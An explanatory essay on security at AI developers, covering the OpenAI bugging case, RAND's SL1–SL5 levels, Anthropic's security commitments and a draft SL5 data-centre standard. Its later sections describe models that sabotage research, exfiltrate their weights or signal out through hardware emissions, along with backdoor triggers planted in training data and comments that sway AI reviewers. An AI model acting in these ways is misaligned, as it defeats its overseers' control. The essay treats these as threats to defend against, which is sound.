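That remedy leaves a second problem, because employees can usually open far more documents than they would ever find on their own. The effort of searching used to give this material some protection, but an AI tool removes that effort. Least privilege controls access to one document or system at a time, so it does little to stop someone from inferring something sensitive from twenty permitted documents. A company can respond by restricting more documents, or by having the tool refuse certain questions, such as where the executives will be next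 week, unless the employee's job requires the answer.

The tool also helps defenders because it records what people ask, while a chat with a colleague usually leaves no record. It is unclear whether OpenAI used that record in time. Fortune asked whether the questions had alerted the company before it found the recorder, but OpenAI had not replied when Gioino's article appeared. An alert on each question would have produced many false alarms, but it is much less common for one person, particularly an engineer, to ask about room sizes, leadership meetings and Saudi ministers.

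### Code that most engineers could read

Some OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. They took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

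Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which was in a single repository (a "monorepo"). Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This resembles the undivided network that segmentation is meant to replace. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company and one of the five sources said that it had since restricted access to sensitive work.

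OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It says the monorepo does not contain all of its code, and does not contain the critical details of its models or the model weights. A spokesperson said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job".

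Both accounts can be true, because a company can lock up its weights and still let thousands of documents about how it makes them circulate freely. The sources are anonymous and part of what they describe is in the past, so their complaints are weak evidence about OpenAI's security today. But OpenAI's reply is mostly about weights and its most sensitive code. Know-how is harder to guard, because researchers have to share it to do their work and discuss much of it in meetings. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder in an executive meeting room could capture valuable plans without access to any of those.

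DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls could have limited what the internal tool revealed, but keeping the recorder out of the room would have required better physical security.

### Speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense, and that speed matters more to them than even protection from hostile governments.

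Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out that lead. A security measure cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 10%, but slows research by 5%.

expected gain = 0.10 × 6 months = 0.6 months a year

cost = 0.05 × 12 months = 0.6 months a year

The company breaks even. If its lead is only one month, the same measure saves 0.1 months but still delays the company by 0.6, so a company that thinks only about its position in the race will reject it. The numbers are invented, but they support part of DePue's claim: the closer the race, the less a company gains from slowing down to prevent theft. They also leave out the wider harm if a hostile government gets the technology. The company bears only some of that harm, which is a reason for governments to set a minimum security standard instead of leaving the choice to companies.

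The calculation applies only to measures that slow research. Splitting up a shared repository probably slows it, at least at first, because engineers can no longer see code they have been building on. Locking a conference room or putting a camera in it barely slows research, so competition is a poor excuse for neglecting either.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that is accurate, management was willing to give up a good deal of other work for security. The move came the month before the recorder appeared, so the recorder cannot have prompted it. The reassignment does not refute the employees' account of earlier years, and it may be temporary.

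### Recruits from the intelligence agencies

AI companies are also hiring people who have worked against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Anthropic, a rival developer, has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. A former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

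The companies are also dividing up their buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This segmentation of offices addresses the weakness alleged in the Alfozan case more directly than any hire does, since OpenAI already had both Mahairas and a team of bug-hunters when someone put a recorder behind the television.

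Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people and what a serious investigation requires, but their old agencies' failures with Hanssen and Snowden are a reason not to expect too much of them. Staff at those agencies accept polygraphs and bag searches as part of the job, but researchers who can easily move to a competitor may not.

Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they had been vetted and hired. Watching only employees with foreign ties would be a poor response, because it would treat many loyal people as suspects and miss spies like Hanssen and Montes, who were both American citizens.

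## RAND's security levels and Anthropic's commitments

A developer that assumes compromise still has to decide which attackers to plan for. Measures that stop a hobbyist will not stop a major intelligence service, and stricter ones that might work can make ordinary research very slow. The choice depends on who would want the model and what they could do to get it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how attackers could steal model weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by strength and described a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5.

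### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing or blackmailing an employee, training an agent to apply for a job, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used most of these methods successfully.

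The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. A defence generally went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the three weakest classes but not the two strongest, so a developer needs defences against those eight only at SL4 and above.

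These scores are informed opinion, and opinions differed much more about states than about criminals. RAND also warns that the scores may be too low, because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. A developer can use the scale to see what protection against a given attacker would probably take, but not to decide which attackers a particular model needs protection from.

### Who may already be inside

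| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may already be inside | Main safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Nobody | Least privilege by broad job role, a second login factor, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Nobody | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, physical security keys |
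| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An employee, or someone with an employee's access | Fewer people with access, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A foreign state's agent, or compromised software and hardware | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, integrity tests for staff |
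| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Anyone | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

At SL2, a whole development team may have access to the weights, so a disgruntled engineer could steal them even if the company keeps out every professional hacker. RAND says this level does not cover insider threats, although insiders are "one of the biggest risks" for a company that has reached it.

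RAND begins to assume compromise in earnest at SL3, where it tells developers to assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected, because they work for the company, know of unreported software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its builders. RAND groups employees with crime syndicates because defending against each costs about the same and the safeguards partly overlap.

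Two of the main safeguards at SL3 are to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and to limit what those people can do with them. Most researchers need to use the weights but not to copy them, so RAND wants them to work through an interface, a small program between the researcher and the file. The interface might accept a request to run the model but have no command for reading out the weights. Least privilege could not stop Ana Montes, because her job required her to know the secrets she passed to Cuba. But a researcher can do most jobs without holding the weights, so an interface can protect the weights even from someone who uses them every day. The interface may have flaws of its own, so RAND wants its code to be short and simple.

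Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Good interfaces make this dispute less important, because someone who can only send requests to a model is less dangerous than someone who can copy it.

SL3 also calls for an insider-threat programme and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, like the one that found the recorder at OpenAI. RAND's account of how spies recruit employees is a reason not to rely on vetting. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign government and invent a story to suit the target. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that they want to slow it down. That employee may have no foreign ties or debts for a background check to find, and may believe that handing over the files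 is right.

At SL4, developers stop trusting software and ordinary hardware at the most critical points. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while a chip is working with them, so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read them. The experts agreed strongly that this was the right next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use. The outbound bandwidth limit also moves into hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a limit set there. Some experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

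RAND's SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. If developers made fake offers to buy secrets from randomly chosen staff, they would go further than the government usually does, by Kelly's account.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose a crime syndicate can get through any one layer one time in ten, and a state can do so one time in two.

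chance of getting through every layer = (chance of getting through one)^(number of layers)

| | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| State | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Two layers protect well against the syndicate but poorly against the state, whose chance of getting through stays above one in a hundred until there are seven layers. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who controls four layers can open all four, and a flaw in one chip may undermine everything that runs on it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

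RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A later draft standard tries to work out what SL5 would require. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that SL3 could stop any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

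### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which ties a model's protection to what it can do. In May 2025 it applied the third level, ASL-3, to its new model Claude Opus 4. The level was meant mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out.

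Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that the security standard covers. They are politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic insiders", and state-sponsored groups that do not specifically target Anthropic. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, insiders working for a state, or "sophisticated insiders".

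The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time, and a basic insider has no access. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access is therefore sophisticated, while a marketing employee without access is basic, however skilled at theft. Because the definition does not mention employment, it could be read to include people at a cloud company that hosts the weights. Despite their similar names, RAND's SL3 is meant to stop employees with access to the weights and ASL-3 is not.

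Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month that it activated the standard. Until 14 May 2025, its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. For weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. Its other concern was that models automating AI research would sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft. Anthropic excluded the most capable states because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

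The argument about the number of employees is weak. A single thief could publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards. If 200 people have access to the weights and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 2%.

chance of a theft ≈ 200 × 0.0001 = 2% a year

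The chance of the weights being stolen may well be lower than the chance of a jailbreak. However, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, whereas nobody can withdraw stolen weights once they are published. But a thief who wanted money or worked for a government would have good reason to keep the weights private, so few people would use them.

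Some of Anthropic's new controls help against the insiders it excluded. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and access expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced an early version of an outbound bandwidth limit. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that an attacker who had otherwise taken over its systems would struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed. When it announced the standard, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

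### The policy in 2026

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

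The recommendations for the industry are much stricter than the 2025 standard. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the second group, it also recommends controls strong enough to prevent even insiders with the greatest possible access from using the models to cause a catastrophe. These controls would cover everyone up to the chief executive, including the people ASL-3 left out.

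SL4 may not be enough to meet Anthropic's goal of stopping even teams backed by leading states from using stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to defend against routine operations by such states, the most capable of which carry out more than 100 a year. A model that could do the work of top researchers would probably be a top-priority target, and RAND's level for those is SL5. Anthropic leaves some room for a higher level by saying that the security requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime.

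Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. Its own plan for automated research includes experimental security projects and central records of all critical development work. AI would search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The company publishes target dates for such work but may change them. As of October 2026, it aimed to have the records and monitoring in place by January 2027 and most of a long list of other security improvements by July 2027.

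Anthropic's goal of studying isolated networks shows how difficult the upper levels are. It had planned to finish a first study by 15 May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it postponed the deadline to 30 September to concentrate on more basic improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on the physical security they would need. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

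### A promise that can be kept

Anthropic (2026) argues that the stricter safeguards in its old policy might have been impossible for one company to achieve, and cites RAND's finding about SL5. It could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. A limited promise is also easier to check, because an auditor can confirm that two people approved each request for access, while nobody can confirm that a company is safe from every intelligence service.

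Critics think the promise has become too small. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about decisions to release models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Critics of the 2025 standard object that it left out employees with access to the weights and states that target the company. These two groups are probably the most likely to carry out a serious theft, because states have the most resources and the employees already have access. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

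Admitting that a defence will not stop a state does not protect the weights, though it is better than pretending otherwise. The lack of protection matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not provide the security a model required. It now commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It says that it may also pause in other cases, but it is not committed to doing so, and it can go on developing a model that it could not keep from a determined state. Whether that is justified depends largely on whether its competitors are close behind and less careful, which a security policy cannot determine.

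Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in September 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In 2024 RAND found that the voluntary policies published by then committed developers to security in proportion to a model's danger but did not yet contain concrete plans for it. A useful comparison between developers starts with the attackers each one leaves out, because similar frameworks can assume very different attackers. For example, one company may plan for a hostile engineer with access to the weights while another does not.

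### Know-how that fits in a conversation

RAND's 2024 report covers only model weights. It excludes model design, partly because so many people need to know it and partly because it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". The OpenAI employees who complained about their company's security were worried about this kind of knowledge.

RAND returned to it in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deal with the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They cite a finding that, in language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress brings three halvings:

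computing power still needed = (1/2)^(24 ÷ 8) = 1/8

A company whose methods are two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power to get the same result. Stealing the current methods would remove that disadvantage, even if the company never got the weights.

The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights and proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the protection of weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A company may still choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

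An outbound bandwidth limit protects model weights much better than it protects insights. If a company lets ten gigabytes a day leave a protected area, one terabyte of weights would take 100 days to remove, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. A thousand characters of code, enough to convey some insights, would take less than a hundredth of a second. The limit also doesn't stop an engineer from explaining the idea to a friend in person.

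The experts in the study rated recruitment and other human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. An attacker's technical strength is therefore a less useful guide to whether it could steal research insights than to whether it could steal model weights. A crime syndicate may be unable to break into a data centre that a state could enter, but either could send someone to a conference to ask questions, and the researcher who answers may not realise that anything has leaked.

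The central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. If 100 researchers all know a new training method, any one of them can reveal it. If the company instead splits the method among four teams and lets only five people know the whole, only those five can reveal all of it, though each of the others can still reveal a quarter. A team that does not know what the others are doing may also repeat their mistakes or miss a connection between two results. Researchers can use weights through an interface without holding a copy, but they have to understand a method to improve it.

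The first two security levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes and divided networks, which the report describes as achievable in a company that still operates much like any other. The fourth and fifth could require isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some of these measures to need government support and years of preparation, and leave companies to decide which are worth adopting.

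Anthropic has taken a small step towards compartmentalisation. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Before that, it had to share them with all staff who held its regular clearance. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The rest of the staff still receive a version with very little removed, because the company relies on employees to object if they think it has misjudged a risk or hidden too much from the public.

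## The draft SL5 standard for AI data centres

RAND's 2024 report described the attackers that an SL5 data centre should stop, but only outlined how to build one. In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of a standard for doing so. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) design most layers on the assumption that an attacker has already beaten another one. The last layer is a physical cap on outgoing data, which should keep the model weights inside even if everything else has failed unnoticed.

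### The authors, the deadline and the attacker

About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators worked on the technical side of the draft standard. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with the caveat that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement.

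The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The standard would not require anyone to do so. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new chips and shielded buildings. Radio shielding, for example, is hard to add once a building is finished. Later versions will cover the rest and build on government standards for secret information. The policy institute IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

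The attacker is a state running one of its top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare this attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. At $250,000 per person per year, salaries alone would use up the full $1 billion in four years, but the state would already have infrastructure and access built up over decades.

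The draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company would earn more from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it might accept a network that no customer can reach. However, the timing is tight. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If either is right, a data centre finished in 2029 would be too late to protect the start of automated AI research.

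### What each layer presumes

| Layer | What it presumes has already failed |
|---|---|
| Isolated network | Any firewall or login that faces the internet |
| Weight enclaves | The isolated network around them |
| Signed code | The controls on who can send programs to an enclave |
| Accelerators closed to their host computer | The host, including its administrator's account |
| Encryptors from two suppliers | The cable between two sites, and one of the encryptors |
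| Two-person approval | The vetting of one employee |
| Five tiers of vetting | The ordinary hiring check |
| Outbound bandwidth limit | All of the above, and the monitoring as well |

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites, such as a data centre and a distant office in San Francisco, but every computer on it must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive information. Red Zones have soundproofed walls and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone slipping in behind a colleague. The doors enforce the access rule, whereas nothing enforced the one at OpenAI's executive conference room. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

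The walls also block radio signals, because computers give off faint emissions that an attacker outside can use to reconstruct some of what they are processing. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send messages out, which would be another reason for shielding.

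This network contains the weight enclaves, separate segments that hold only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Developers train, run and adjust the model there, and study its internal workings. All other work happens outside the enclaves, so an attacker who gets onto the isolated network through a smuggled device or a corrupt employee must still cross another boundary to reach the weights.

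Experiments that the model designs also run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. Automated research would produce far more code than people could fully review, and the draft allows unreviewed code to run only away from the weights.

### Code and chips

An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Each signature depends on the exact contents of the program, so changing a single character makes the signature invalid. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so an intruder there has only approved programs to work with.

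An attacker may still be able to steal model weights using only approved programs. Suppose one approved operation adds two blocks of numbers and another sends a result to the host computer. An attacker could add zero to a block of weights and send out the unchanged block, stealing it in two permitted steps. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent it. Chips could be designed to accept operations only in an approved order, or many steps could be merged into a single program that engineers can verify as a whole. It is not yet clear that either defence is practical for everyday training and research.

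The chips that do the model's calculations are called accelerators, and an ordinary computer, the host, manages each one. The host runs much more software than the accelerator and so has more flaws to exploit. The draft assumes that the attacker fully controls the host. Data reaches the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation, encrypts the result and only then restores the host's access. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send one another, and each proves its identity with a key that its manufacturer built into it.

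No accelerator on sale does all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's own processor to keep the rest of the host out, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to resist attackers who can physically open the machine. Manufacturers have to include such features before they finalise a chip's design, so AI companies need to ask for them years ahead.

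The manufacturer is also the weak point. Its keys determine which basic software a chip will accept, and the authors acknowledge that an attacker who altered the chip at the factory could bypass every other mechanism. The memory isolation, the encryption and the checks on signed code all run on the same chip, so a single hidden flaw in it could make all three fail together (a common-cause failure).

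The draft deals with this problem better on the links between sites. Traffic passes through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers, so if one has a flaw or back door, the other still protects the data. But the suppliers may use the same encryption method, and then anyone who breaks that method can defeat both devices. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

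### Five tiers of staff

Every job in the company gets one of five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to the protected models and the systems around them.

| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
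| SenL-3 | The same form, with closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person rules |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Also intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

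The form copies the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. The spy Ana Montes passed the government's fuller checks several times, so a private version will surely miss some spies. Thiergart and colleagues call their version the strongest feasible private approximation and say it may not be enough.

The draft standard cites the weakness of private vetting as a reason for two-person approval. Any operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. Unlike the NSA's two-person rule for machine rooms, a split key applies to the operation itself, wherever the two people are.

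Two of the draft's rules are hard to follow together. Every terminal on the network must be in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A SenL-3 researcher who runs small experiments and never touches the weights would need a custodian to escort them all day. A company with 300 such researchers would have to hire many escorts or promote most of the researchers to SenL-5, and promoting them would defeat the purpose of having few custodians.

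A later revision may ease this. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026) dates the latest update to 4 June 2026, although the version number is still 0.1. The vetting requirement in the revised text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers to people with unescorted access to the enclaves, who should be a much smaller group. The text also lets companies either use the SenL tiers or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears their staff. The partnership gives stronger assurance but might need new legislation.

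The government had begun to move in the same direction. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in early June told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help they could give.

Government vetting could create problems of its own. In *Security*, a talk given the year before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff were not US citizens. Her figures were informal, but Just Security has since cited a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until companies objected. The draft still leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard and whether privacy laws in California and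 Illinois allow the monitoring it calls for.

### The outbound bandwidth limit

The draft puts a limit on outbound bandwidth in hardware at the edge of each enclave. Unlike most safeguards against theft, the limit doesn't depend on detecting the thief or on the thief lacking some permission. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a hard cap that still holds if attackers get around the other mechanisms or go undetected.

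time to remove a file = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (eight trillion bits), and the company also has a secret training method that fits in 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text or code.

| Limit | One terabyte of weights | A 10-kilobyte secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.08 seconds |
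| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 0.8 seconds |

An attacker could steal the weights in an afternoon at a gigabit per second, but would have to stay hidden for two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The draft leaves each company to choose a rate that suits its model and its attackers, and lists the right threshold among its open questions.

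The times in the table are optimistic for the defender. Engineers can often compress a model to about a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. A thief might settle for the compressed version, which would cut 93 days to 23. If a company kept copies in four enclaves, each with its own limit, an intruder in all four could take a different quarter of the compressed model from each and finish in under six days. The limit should therefore cover all copies together and be based on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

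It also covers only the network connection. Transfers too large for that connection travel between sites on encrypted drives, and someone who stole a drive and its key would immediately have the weights. Two-person approval has to protect those transfers.

The limit cannot be lower than the rate at which the enclave needs to send out legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues therefore make the limit conditional on the weights being substantially larger than the outputs that cross the boundary. Otherwise, they say, a company needs other controls.

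fastest possible theft = size of the weights ÷ legitimate output per day

If an enclave only needs to send out 10 gigabytes of results a day, a limit set at that level means a thief would need 100 days to take a terabyte of weights. If it has to send out 500 gigabytes a day, the thief would need only two days, and the limit is nearly useless. A thief who used the whole allowance would delay everyone else's work, which someone should notice. Taking only a tenth of the allowance would be harder to detect but would take ten times as long.

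A limit of 100 kilobits per second is ample for text that people will read. It lets through about 12,500 characters, or 2,000 words, every second, enough to keep 500 people reading without a break. But if 10,000 AI agents shared the connection to send their results, each could send only about one word every five seconds. Automated research, the draft's main use case, is also the use most likely to strain the limit.

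Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. A company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or send out summaries instead of raw results. It can have the protected model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside carry out. It can also strip out the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but this would hide the reasoning from anyone monitoring the model from outside, so the monitoring would have to move into the enclave too. The June revision, in SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, leaves these suggestions unchanged.

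### What the limit does not stop

The right-hand column of the table shows the main gap. The draft lists research methods among the assets to protect, but it has to rely on closed rooms, vetting and monitoring to do so.

An intruder may not need to remove the model. Someone who can send requests to it inside the enclave could have it write attack software or solve a research problem, and then take only the answer, which may be a few kilobytes.

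The limit does not prevent sabotage either, because a saboteur with access to the training data or weights can corrupt the data or change a small part of the weights without sending anything out. Thiergart argued in her talk that sabotage becomes more attractive as countries' AI capabilities converge. A state with an equally good model has less reason to steal its rival's, but it would gain a great deal by delaying that rival just as automated research was accelerating. The victim might mistake the damage for a disappointing training run.

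The draft SL5 standard lets a company choose which of the intelligence agencies' building rules to apply, depending on whether it is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, stolen methods and models acting on their own. A company that plans only for theft may build a cheaper room and later find that it does not protect against the other threats.

### Misaligned models

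Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as "a distinct form of insider threat". But version 0.1 has no safeguards specific to misaligned models. They explain that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models, and they expect later versions to address the threat more directly. SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model*, from June, keeps the insider-threat classification. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype tool for selecting safeguards, treats "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption, alongside "Distrust Construction Firms".

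A model trying to escape would face the same limit as a thief, because it too would have to get its weights out. At one megabit per second, that would take the same 93 days.

The overlap is much smaller for sabotage. A model that does research is supposed to write code, design experiments and report results, so it can do harm without crossing any boundary. A signature shows that nobody has changed a program since the company approved it, but not that whoever approved it understood what it would do. The vetting tiers are little help because they rely on life histories, referees and criminal records, which a model doesn't have.

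Thiergart said in 2025 that no specification could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment would allow time to find something better.

### Hostile data

An isolated network still has to import data, and the data may carry an attack. Someone can plant documents on the web that train a model to behave normally until it encounters a certain phrase, and then to do something harmful. Other texts can manipulate a model that reads them while working, such as code comments that cause an AI reviewer to approve the program.

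The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes automatic screening. The rule covers text, images, sound, video and code. People review all of the flagged data or a sample of it. A sample might be necessary when a company imports a lot of data. If it imported a billion documents and the screening wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewing those million documents at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

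False alarms are a smaller problem than documents that the screening wrongly passes, because people may never look at those documents. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that the layer needs research breakthroughs which may never come. They ask companies to record which version of the screening passed each item so that the companies can recheck old data when the methods improve, although a model may already have learned from that data by then.

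### Training across several sites

Developers may want to spread a large training run over several data centres, because one site cannot always supply enough electricity and chips. The sites then have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, which can be about as large as the weights themselves. Under the draft, each enclave must stay in one building and may not connect directly to another, so developers have to move updates above the limit on encrypted drives.

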